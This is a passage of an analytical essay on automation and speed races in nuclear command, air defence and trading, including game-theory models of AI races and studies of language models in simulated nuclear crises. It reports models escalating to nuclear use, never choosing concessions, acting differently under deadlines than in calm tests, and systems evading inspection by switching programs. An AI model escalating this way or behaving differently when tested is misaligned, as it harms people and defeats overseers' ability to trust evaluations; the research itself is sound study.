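| Confirmation by two kinds of sensor | Acting on a fault in one sensor | No, it uses time up |
| Code locks | Launch by someone without the codes | No |
| Two-person rules | Launch by one person acting alone | No |
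| Hotlines | Misunderstanding between leaders | Sometimes, in a slow crisis |
| Launch notifications | Mistaking a test or research rocket for an attack | Indirectly, by preventing alarms |

A single fault is unlikely to cause false alarms in both satellites and radars, but an American president who waits for both to detect an attack has only about eight minutes left to decide whether to launch.

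Code locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack, so the locks don't necessarily keep the decision with a president. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

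Two-person rules prevent an American missile officer from carrying out a launch order alone, but the president can give the order without anyone's agreement. Wellerstein (2020) found that in practically every nuclear-armed state, authority to use the weapons appeared to rest with one head of state. The Soviet Union was probably different. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the party leader couldn't order a launch without the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Such a rule guards against one person's bad judgment, but bringing the people together takes time.

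Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis took hours to arrive. The hotline is most useful in a crisis that lasts for days. If warheads appeared to be minutes away, a leader might not reach the other side in time and would have little reason to believe a denial.

Launch notifications work earlier, by warning the other side before a missile is launched. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. A notice helps only if it reaches the radar operators, and apparently it didn't when Norway launched a research rocket in 1995. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russians recognized the false alarm about eight minutes after it began, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a nuclear launch decision.

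### The case for an American Dead Hand

Two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in a 2019 article that the United States needed an automatic response of its own. Fast, manoeuvring missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with so little warning that a president might die before giving an order. An enemy who expected this might be tempted to attack. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made beforehand. In their view, people would still make the judgment, but in calmer conditions.

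The argument for automating the launch decision is based on a real gap, since a submarine may survive an attack that kills everyone entitled to give it orders. But neither way of building such a system is very attractive. If it fires on warning, it is exposed to the kind of computer errors that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, with nobody to notice that the data look wrong. If it waits for nuclear explosions, it avoids most of that danger but no longer needs a machine's speed, so surviving officers could make the decision.

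The United States has relied on officers for this. From 1961 to 1990, it kept a general airborne around the clock, ready to take command if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. Blair wrote that American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's. Giving officers this authority also risks a mistaken launch, but an officer can wait or refuse if something seems wrong. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the proposal, although he favoured using AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces.

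### What governments have promised

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, but the statements cover different things.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in August 2022, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" appears to include the warning that reaches a leader. President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in November 2024, and didn't mention warning.

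American law emphasises the human role in carrying out a launch decision. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, but this is a statement of policy and not a ban. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred the use of funds to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but Congress didn't enact it. The Trump administration repeated the American pledge in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

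Russia said in 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. But in 2024 it opposed including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that the law doesn't define it. China, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control, in different words.

The survey lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law instead states that a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. This may refer to orders given to officers in advance rather than to a machine launching the weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect automatic launch to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and a leader who fears a decapitation strike has the strongest reason to consider it.

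None of the pledges specifies how much time or information the human must have. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording, because officers in a bunker would make the final decision. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control". The Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to enforce the principle.

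Verification would be difficult even with agreed definitions. Inspectors can count missiles, but a computer can run one program during their visit and another afterwards, and no state would willingly show a rival how its launch system works. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) therefore recommends that states also limit themselves. Self-restraint is more plausible here than in many kinds of arms control, because a leader who automates the launch gives up personal control over the most important decision he could make, and he might want to keep that control whatever his rivals did.

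### Could AI make the final decision hollow?

A leader can keep the final decision and still have little reliable information to base it on. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. People made every decision, but they relied on an analyst who had misidentified the cargo while using AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the error.

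Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always passed on doubtful information, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident without seeing where the data came from. Automation bias could have the same effect on officers assessing a missile warning, who would have much less time than the people planning to board a ship.

The American officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare the computers' output with data directly from the sensors. Officers could lose that ability if an AI system combined all the data into one assessment, such as "attack, 97% likely", and no longer showed them the separate readings. The figure would also be hard to trust. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test the system on simulations, and an enemy might try to deceive it.

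An AI program could also help by comparing the sensors and pointing out where they disagree, which might expose a fault sooner than a tired officer would. Lin suggests using AI to strengthen human oversight. The benefit depends on whether officers can still check the readings themselves and whether the program must report its uncertainty as well as its conclusion.

A president who can rely on submarines to retaliate after an attack has much less need to trust an AI's warning, because he can wait to see whether any warheads detonate.

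## Did knowing the risks slow these races?

Some people understood the dangers well before anything went wrong. Eleven years before Patriot shot down two allied jets, John Hawley warned American air defenders about the weaknesses of people who supervise automation. Accidental nuclear war was already a familiar subject in 1960, when the economist Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that could survive an attack. Yet the United States added launch on warning to its war plan in 1979.

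People may ignore such warnings. But even people who believe a warning may go ahead, if holding back alone would leave them worse off.

### Two games

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to automate a decision or keep human review of it. The table shows what one side gets, after allowing for accidents the machines might cause.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep review | 3 | 0 |
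| Automate | 4 | 2 |

Each side does better by automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing the danger doesn't change either side's choice, because the payoffs already include it.

Now suppose that automating alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the accidents are worse than people had thought. Each side then does better to keep review if it expects its rival to keep it, but should still automate if it expects its rival to automate. This is an assurance game, in which each side will keep review if it is sure enough that the other will.

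Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps review. Keeping review then gives 3*p* on average, and automating gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Keeping review is better when 3*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, which is when *p* is above 0.8. A side that is 75% sure its rival will keep review will therefore still automate.

The threshold is this high because a side loses 2 if it wrongly trusts its rival, but only 0.5 if it wrongly distrusts it. Protecting a side that keeps review when its rival doesn't would lower the threshold. If that side got 1.5 instead of 0, it would need to be only 50% sure that its rival would keep review too. If it got more than 2, it would keep review whatever its rival did.

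Learning about a danger can slow a race if it changes which choice is best, for instance by showing that automating alone is worth 2.5 rather than 4. A more vivid description of a danger that both sides have already considered shouldn't make a difference.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can speed up or slow down their development of a technology at any moment. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, racing at all times is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

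Greater danger doesn't always deter racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, firms race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest and makes its opponents more likely to race. People who agree that a technology is dangerous can therefore disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about the payoffs.

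### Schelling and the burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how two sides that both want peace might still end up fighting. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder might shoot because he fears the burglar will, and the burglar, who can guess this, might shoot first. Schelling wanted to know whether small fears could grow this way between rational people.

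In the version reprinted in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each country a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack. Each country also has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If the rival's probability is *q*, the average payoff is 0.5(1 − *q*) for attacking first and (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q* for holding fire. Holding fire is better as long as *q* is below 0.5.

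If both probabilities are 20%, both countries choose to hold fire, and the chance that either attacks stays at 20%, unchanged by their fear of each other's fear. But if one country's probability rises above 50%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the unreliable country, expecting this, attacks too. War becomes certain, even if the other country is perfectly reliable.

The same reasoning gives the 0.8 figure in the assurance game. Schelling's general rule compares the loss from attacking wrongly with the loss from waiting wrongly. For automation those losses are 0.5 and 2, so a side can tolerate odds of one to four, or a 20% chance, that its rival will automate. It therefore needs a probability of at least 0.8 that its rival will hold back.

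Schelling thought the result would be different if people shot from nervousness rather than calculation. The householder's fright makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar, which gives the householder more reason to be afraid, so fear can build gradually. This version seems closer to a nuclear crisis with minutes to decide. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines on a false alarm. This could have frightened Soviet commanders who were watching, and any Soviet preparations would have made the alarm look more real.

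### Is it safer to know how a rival is doing?

In Schelling's model, each country knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason. Models of technology races usually concern information about how capable the rivals are instead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If the teams are completely hostile, a rival's success is also worth 0.

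All the teams know exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety. What varies is whether they know their own and each other's capabilities.

Suppose two completely hostile teams both know that one is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the other team has no reason to try to catch up, because it could do so only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would make a disaster certain if it won. If the leader chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore settles on 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. A leader a full point ahead could take every precaution.

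The table gives the chance of disaster when two teams compete, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. In the second row, a rival's success is worth 0.5 to a team. Capability also varies less in that row, so cutting safety has more effect on which team wins.

| | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hostility, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
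| Partial hostility, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, two strong teams will also take big risks if their capabilities are close. In the first row, this is worse than each team knowing only its own capability, but in the second row it is better.

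In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by varying how decisive a small lead is. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time, and at 50 it wins 99%. If small leads are very decisive and the rivals are hostile, openness (knowing each other's capability) is more dangerous than secrecy, as in the first model. If luck matters more, openness is safer, because rivals that are far apart relax and close rivals gain less from cutting safety. In one example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

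Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with their own 40. The example supports the idea that ignorance of a rival's weakness can drive a race. It fits less well with the idea that a leader relaxes once it knows it is far ahead, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

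The scientists who developed the first atomic bomb studied one of its dangers carefully, but for much of the war they didn't know how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the first test went ahead in 1945, although some worry remained. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

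Openness looks better when rivals can respond to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back partly because its rival would start racing if it saw the firm speed up. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before the rival notices. The longer this delay, the harder it is to sustain restraint, unless the danger is very high, so firms can gain by committing to reveal their progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, each team chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can use the information to catch a rival cheating.

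People in a laboratory version of such a race behaved in ways that fit both ideas. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain their choices. So learning about a rival could make participants more reckless or more careful, depending on what they learned.

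### Which game were these people playing?

Stock traders' spending on speed is close to a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms had already automated the trades, so they were deciding how much to spend, not whether to keep people in charge. The earlier switch from people to programs fits the dilemma poorly because it would have been profitable even without a race. A slow market maker could also leave the race and break even, a much better outcome than the 0 in the table represents.

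In air defence, a ship's automatic gun is useful against a fast missile whether or not the enemy's ships have automatic guns too. If both navies install them, both may be safer, so a promise of mutual restraint would help neither. There is a slower race between missiles and defences, but the automation itself mostly endangers friendly aircraft and airliners. A navy that understands this risk can reduce it alone, for example by using the automatic mode only when the threat justifies it.

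Nuclear posture resembles an assurance game, since each side would rather that neither attacked but may want to launch quickly if it expects an attack. The 1979 decision to add launch on warning fits this game only loosely, because American officials worried less about Soviet launch speed than about their own vulnerable silos. The table's payoffs also don't explain why Soviet officials rejected automatic launch, since they believed the Americans had automated, which is a reason to automate in an assurance game. They seem to have trusted their submarines and mobile missiles to survive an attack, so their payoff for being the only side to keep review would have been higher than the 2 in the table.

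In all these games, a country or company is also a single player who knows the risks and makes the choice. In practice, the people who knew the risks often didn't make the decisions. Hawley studied Patriot's crews but didn't set their training, and Odom's case against launch on warning probably went no further than his boss. At Knight Capital, emails about the fault reached staff who generally didn't read them. Rivals' speed doesn't explain these failures, and each organisation could have fixed its own without an agreement with its rivals.

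### When did knowledge lead to action?

The most common trigger for action was a highly visible disaster. American regulators approved market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash and limits on trading in individual shares after the 2010 crash. The Army rewrote Patriot's software after the deaths in 2003, and the Navy corrected its Aegis software after the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet. In Patriot's case, test reports had described the fault years earlier. The disaster probably led to a fix when the reports had not because senior people learned of it and could not easily argue that the problem was minor.

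This pattern may be partly an illusion. When people heed a warning and nothing happens, there is no accident report. The USS Stark's crew knew that an automatic gun might shoot at friendly aircraft and normally kept it in manual mode, but that choice is on record only because two missiles hit the ship. Fixes after a disaster were also usually narrow. After the false alarms of 1980, American officers got better ways to check a warning, but the president got no more time to decide.

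Action was easier where one authority could bind all the rivals. The SEC's 2010 ban on unchecked orders slowed every broker's clients alike, so no broker lost business by complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a regulator fines anyone who automates. A fine between 1 and 2 creates an assurance game, because automating alone is then worth less than the 3 each side gets when both keep review. A fine above 2 makes keeping review the better choice whatever the rival does.

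Nobody can impose such a fine on the United States and Russia, so both must benefit from keeping any agreement between them. Their 1988 promise to announce missile launches was easy to keep because it reduced false alarms and slowed neither side's forces. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes another kind of bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both countries prefer it to a race.

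Finally, people acted on the risks they knew about when doing so helped their own side regardless of what the rival did. Britain, for example, kept its nuclear weapons on submarines and lengthened their notice to fire without waiting for Russia to do the same.

Schelling found that a country can even gain by weakening itself. Suppose its rival has a 60% chance of attacking without good reason, and its own chance is 20%. If the country can surprise the rival, it will want to attack first. The rival knows this and attacks too, so both get 0. If the country visibly gives up its ability to surprise the rival, neither chooses to attack, and the country gets 0.08 on average. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Schelling argued more generally in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal measures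 for arms stabilization* (2005), that a country could improve its military position by cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack.

### Why are limits on software speed hard to verify?

Two countries in an assurance game could agree to keep human review, but each would want evidence that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues consider it uncertain whether anyone could verify limits on AI development and whether states would accept the monitoring required.

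A limit on how fast software may act is even harder to check. A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can see the work. A Patriot battery looks the same from outside whether it needs an operator's approval to fire or fires automatically, and the crew can switch modes in moments. So an inspector who sees that the battery requires approval learns very little about whether it still would in the first hour of a war.

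Suppose one side is 70% sure that its rival is keeping a promise of human review. It runs an inspection that would expose half of all cheats, and finds nothing. Its confidence rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 82%, which is just enough for it to hold back in the assurance game. Even a poor inspection can therefore be useful. But if a cheat can switch to human review before the inspectors arrive and switch back when they leave, the inspection exposes nobody, so the side's confidence stays at 70% and it automates.

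Even full access to the computers wouldn't establish whether an operator had exercised judgment. Records might show that an operator approved every shot, but not whether the operator had time to think or simply pressed the button each time.

Stock exchanges don't have this problem because every order passes through their own equipment, while two hostile armies have no such equipment between them. An exchange can time a firm's messages to within billionths of a second, or delay them all with a coil of cable, without knowing anything about the firm's software.

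Countries can get some of the same effect from physical steps that are slow to reverse, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. Inspectors can check where the warheads are, and putting them back would take hours or days, during which a rival might notice and respond. This works for nuclear weapons that a country expects never to use, but a ship's defences have to be ready whenever a missile might appear.

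## Which differences between these cases and AI matter?

The best-known attempt to apply these cases to AI is the flash war argument. An early version appeared in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* in April 2015, and Paul Scharre has become its most prominent advocate. The argument assumes that speed gives an advantage in war, that rivals copy whoever gets faster, that their systems interact in ways nobody predicted, and that nobody can call a halt.

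### The flash war argument

Speed clearly helps a defender. By 2018, at least 30 countries had air defences with automatic modes, Scharre told the Carnegie Council. The advantage is less certain over a whole war, because a country fighting at machine speed can lose sooner as well as win sooner, as Michael Horowitz pointed out in NTI's *Risky Business*.

Rivals have copied some fast or autonomous weapons but not others. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that could fly over the horizon and search for Soviet ships by itself, but the Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told Scharre that a crew that didn't know where the enemy was had little reason to use an expensive missile to search for it. He expects drones to change this, because a drone that finds nothing can return.

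Defense One gives the example of two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs interacted in an unpredicted way. One seller's program set its price for a biology textbook at 1.27059 times the other seller's price, while the other seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each program was harmless alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, and the textbook's real price did exceed $23 million in April 2011. Armed forces face a harder version of this problem. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a military can test its own systems but doesn't know how they will interact with the enemy's.

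Markets have circuit breakers, but there is no way to "call timeout" in war, which Scharre considers the most frightening part. He thinks it might take several decades for fighting in general to become too fast for people to control.

The 2010 flash crash supports the third premise better than the fourth. The trading programs interacted in a way nobody had planned, but a person could have paused the sale that triggered them.

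### Speed, deterrence and bluff

Horowitz is more concerned with how speed affects deterrence. In TNSR's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, he describes machine-speed conflict as a particular risk for states whose second-strike forces are insecure. Such a state may fear that a fast conventional attack could destroy its nuclear weapons before its leaders react. That fear gives it a reason to fire early or to automate part of its nuclear forces, even if its enemy never planned a nuclear war.

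Delegation can also serve as a threat. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) retells Horowitz's alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American ships enforce the blockade with weapons that fire automatically at any ship that crosses the line. If Soviet leaders believe the weapons are automatic, they become the ones who decide whether to start a war. But they can't see the software, so they may suspect a bluff. The United States would then risk an accidental shot without deterring anyone.

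In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), human players changed how much autonomy their forces had in order to show resolve, and the speed of those forces led to escalation that nobody had intended. The game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attack that kills a crew is more likely to bring retaliation.

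The wargame showed that people who understand an automated system can still lose control of a crisis. It can't show how often this would happen, because the players had to imagine how the machines would behave, and nobody's life depended on the result. A later RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology typically enables deterrence failure but is not its main cause. The greatest danger came from several technologies combining to worsen older problems.

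### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The history of speed competition suggests that rivals will delegate decisions to AI and that some of the resulting accidents will happen faster than the people in charge can respond. A difference between the earlier cases and AI can make one of these outcomes more likely and the other less likely.

Nobody can undo a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled the most mispriced trades of the 2010 flash crash. Commanders therefore have more to lose from a machine's mistake than traders do, which makes trading a weaker guide to what armed forces will delegate. Trading also understates the harm if they delegate anyway. Trading firms could learn from frequent errors that were mostly cheap, whereas the US Army learned its most important lesson about the Patriot missile system from errors that killed three people.

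The harm a military mistake does depends on the target. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. As drones replace crewed aircraft, more military mistakes will destroy equipment instead of killing people. Those mistakes will resemble trading losses, and commanders will have less reason to insist on approving each shot.

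### No referee between states

A flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash because no authority can halt both armies. An essay in Defense One describes a hypothetical conflict between two countries whose cyber defences automatically attack the source of any intrusion. Country A tries to steal information, Country B's system strikes back, A's system retaliates, and the attacks spread to new networks. If people in B notice and switch off their counterattacks, A's system may keep attacking. The essay recommends keeping a person in each system as a "human circuit breaker", but that person would hesitate to stop the counterattacks because the other side might continue.

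One country can still end some exchanges on its own by limiting its response in advance. If countries A and B each answer every attack with one 1.5 times as large, each round is 2.25 times as destructive as the last. If B instead answers with attacks only 0.6 times as large, each round is 0.9 times the size of the last, and the exchange dies out. But B then suffers 10 units of damage for every 6 it inflicts. Amazon's price spiral would have ended the same way if the second bookseller had charged 75% of the first one's price.

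Physical distance also slows war. A program may choose a target in a thousandth of a second, but a missile can take minutes to arrive, and a ship that has used up its missiles has to sail to port for more. People can use some of that time to make decisions. Cyberattacks have almost no such delays, so the stock market is a better precedent for them than for fighting between ships or aircraft.

### Judgment instead of fixed rules

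The Phalanx gun and Knight Capital's order router followed rules that people had written. Today's AI can handle situations nobody listed beforehand, and it may judge some of them better than a frightened person with 10 seconds to decide. People would then have a reason to delegate even without a rival to keep up with, so they may give AI more decisions than the older cases suggest.

Scharre and his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, disagreed about what an automated system would have done in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983. Scharre said it would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. Rodriguez replied that developers can train a language model to be cautious, and that the model could work out why an attack with only five missiles made little sense. She may be right that a model could reason this way, but an officer also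 needs to know that it will do so every time.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested this kind of reliability. They asked eight language models questions based on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose anything from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of those questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others.

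The models' choices also varied by country, with a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference could be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. But a commander can read Phalanx's rules before switching it on, and can learn much less about what a language model will do next from a few trials. The danger of unexpected interactions is therefore greater with AI than with the older systems.

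AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Scharre sees a legitimate case for using it to detect an attack sooner and make the warning more reliable.

### Delegation without a race for speed

Much of the work that people give to AI, such as drafting a contract or writing software, can wait an hour for somebody to check it. Organisations delegate this work because AI is cheaper or does it better, and people can still check it even if a rival reacts faster. This is the most important reason to doubt that speed competition is a good precedent for AI in general.

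Cost can lead companies to cut human review even when they have no need for speed. Programs replaced human market makers under similar cost pressure. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports a day and a person needs 10 minutes to review each. The company needs 21 full-time reviewers, who may cost far more than the AI. A rival that reviews one report in 20 needs only one reviewer and can charge less. Checking 50 reports a day would still catch common errors quickly, but would probably miss rare ones.

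Kulveit and colleagues argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work, competition could push organisations to rely less and less on people, who could lose influence without any sudden failure. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie call such dangers systemic risks, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

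The trading and military cases offer only limited support for the claim that people could gradually lose influence to AI. They show that competition can replace people in particular jobs, but the exchanges, navies and governments involved still answered to people afterwards. Gradual change also gives voters and lawmakers years to respond, whereas a ship's crew has seconds. But reform in the older cases usually followed an obvious disaster, and a slow loss of influence might never produce one.

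### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

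| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which a side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 95% |
| Games in which a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 76% |
| Nuclear threats or attacks after which the opponent de-escalated | 25% |
| Times any model chose one of the eight concessions | 0 |

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly while showing restraint. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and always crossed the threshold to tactical nuclear use. A test in calm conditions could therefore have given a misleading picture of its behavior in a crisis. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The deadlines also limited the number of turns rather than the time for thought, and the games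 tested the models' judgment, not the effects of machine speed.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's games, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule meant to simulate accidents raised it to all-out war. The rule could make an action more aggressive but never less. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, illustrates the problem with its own title, which is true of these games but mostly reflects how Payne designed the accidents.

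### Why did the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training data. Famous books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

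Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the games caused the escalation instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference mattered.

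Payne's instructions probably encouraged escalation. They gave one leader a taste for risk and, in some scenarios, told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Other simulations have been less violent. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that nuclear use usually stayed limited and that stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common endings.

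The length of the games also helps explain why Payne's results look so much worse than those of Jensen and colleagues, whose models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers about escalation. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. So a model that almost always holds back can still be dangerous if someone relies on it throughout a long crisis. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the scenarios, the models or the way each move provoked the next.

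Models may also become less careful as a crisis continues. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three older models in 90 simulated conflicts. The average score for the civilian harm they accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

### Can simple instructions restrain them?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two remedies for escalation that need no technical skill. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, ten times for each remedy. They scored every action, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

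| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Much less randomness in its answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider risks and objectives first | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions in total across the ten runs without any change, and none with the instruction to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

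The experiment shows that a sentence or two of instructions can change a model's tendency to escalate. It supports the conclusion about restrictions less well, because it tested one model in one scenario, which began with no invasion or cyberattack, and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. Competition might also lead officers to remove an instruction that makes a model cautious if they expect caution to lose, as GPT-5.2's restraint did in every game without a deadline.

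None of these simulations can show whether a government would follow a model's advice, or how a frightened leader and a model would influence each other. There is also no real nuclear war between states to check the results against. Running more games with the same model measures its behavior more precisely but doesn't show whether that behavior is realistic. Jensen and colleagues add that their findings apply only to the model versions they tested, which developers replace often.

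### Four predictions

The older cases and these differences support four predictions that events could prove wrong:

- If a nuclear-armed state is confident that it could retaliate after an attack, it will keep people in the launch decision. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France will all do so until at least the end of 2035. Good evidence that any of them had allowed a machine to launch nuclear weapons without a person's approval would refute this.
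- If automated systems belonging to two states exchange attacks without new human orders by the end of 2035, the first such exchange will be between computer networks or uncrewed craft, and people will stop it before it kills 100 people. The prediction fails if the first exchange involves crewed ships or aircraft, or if it kills more.
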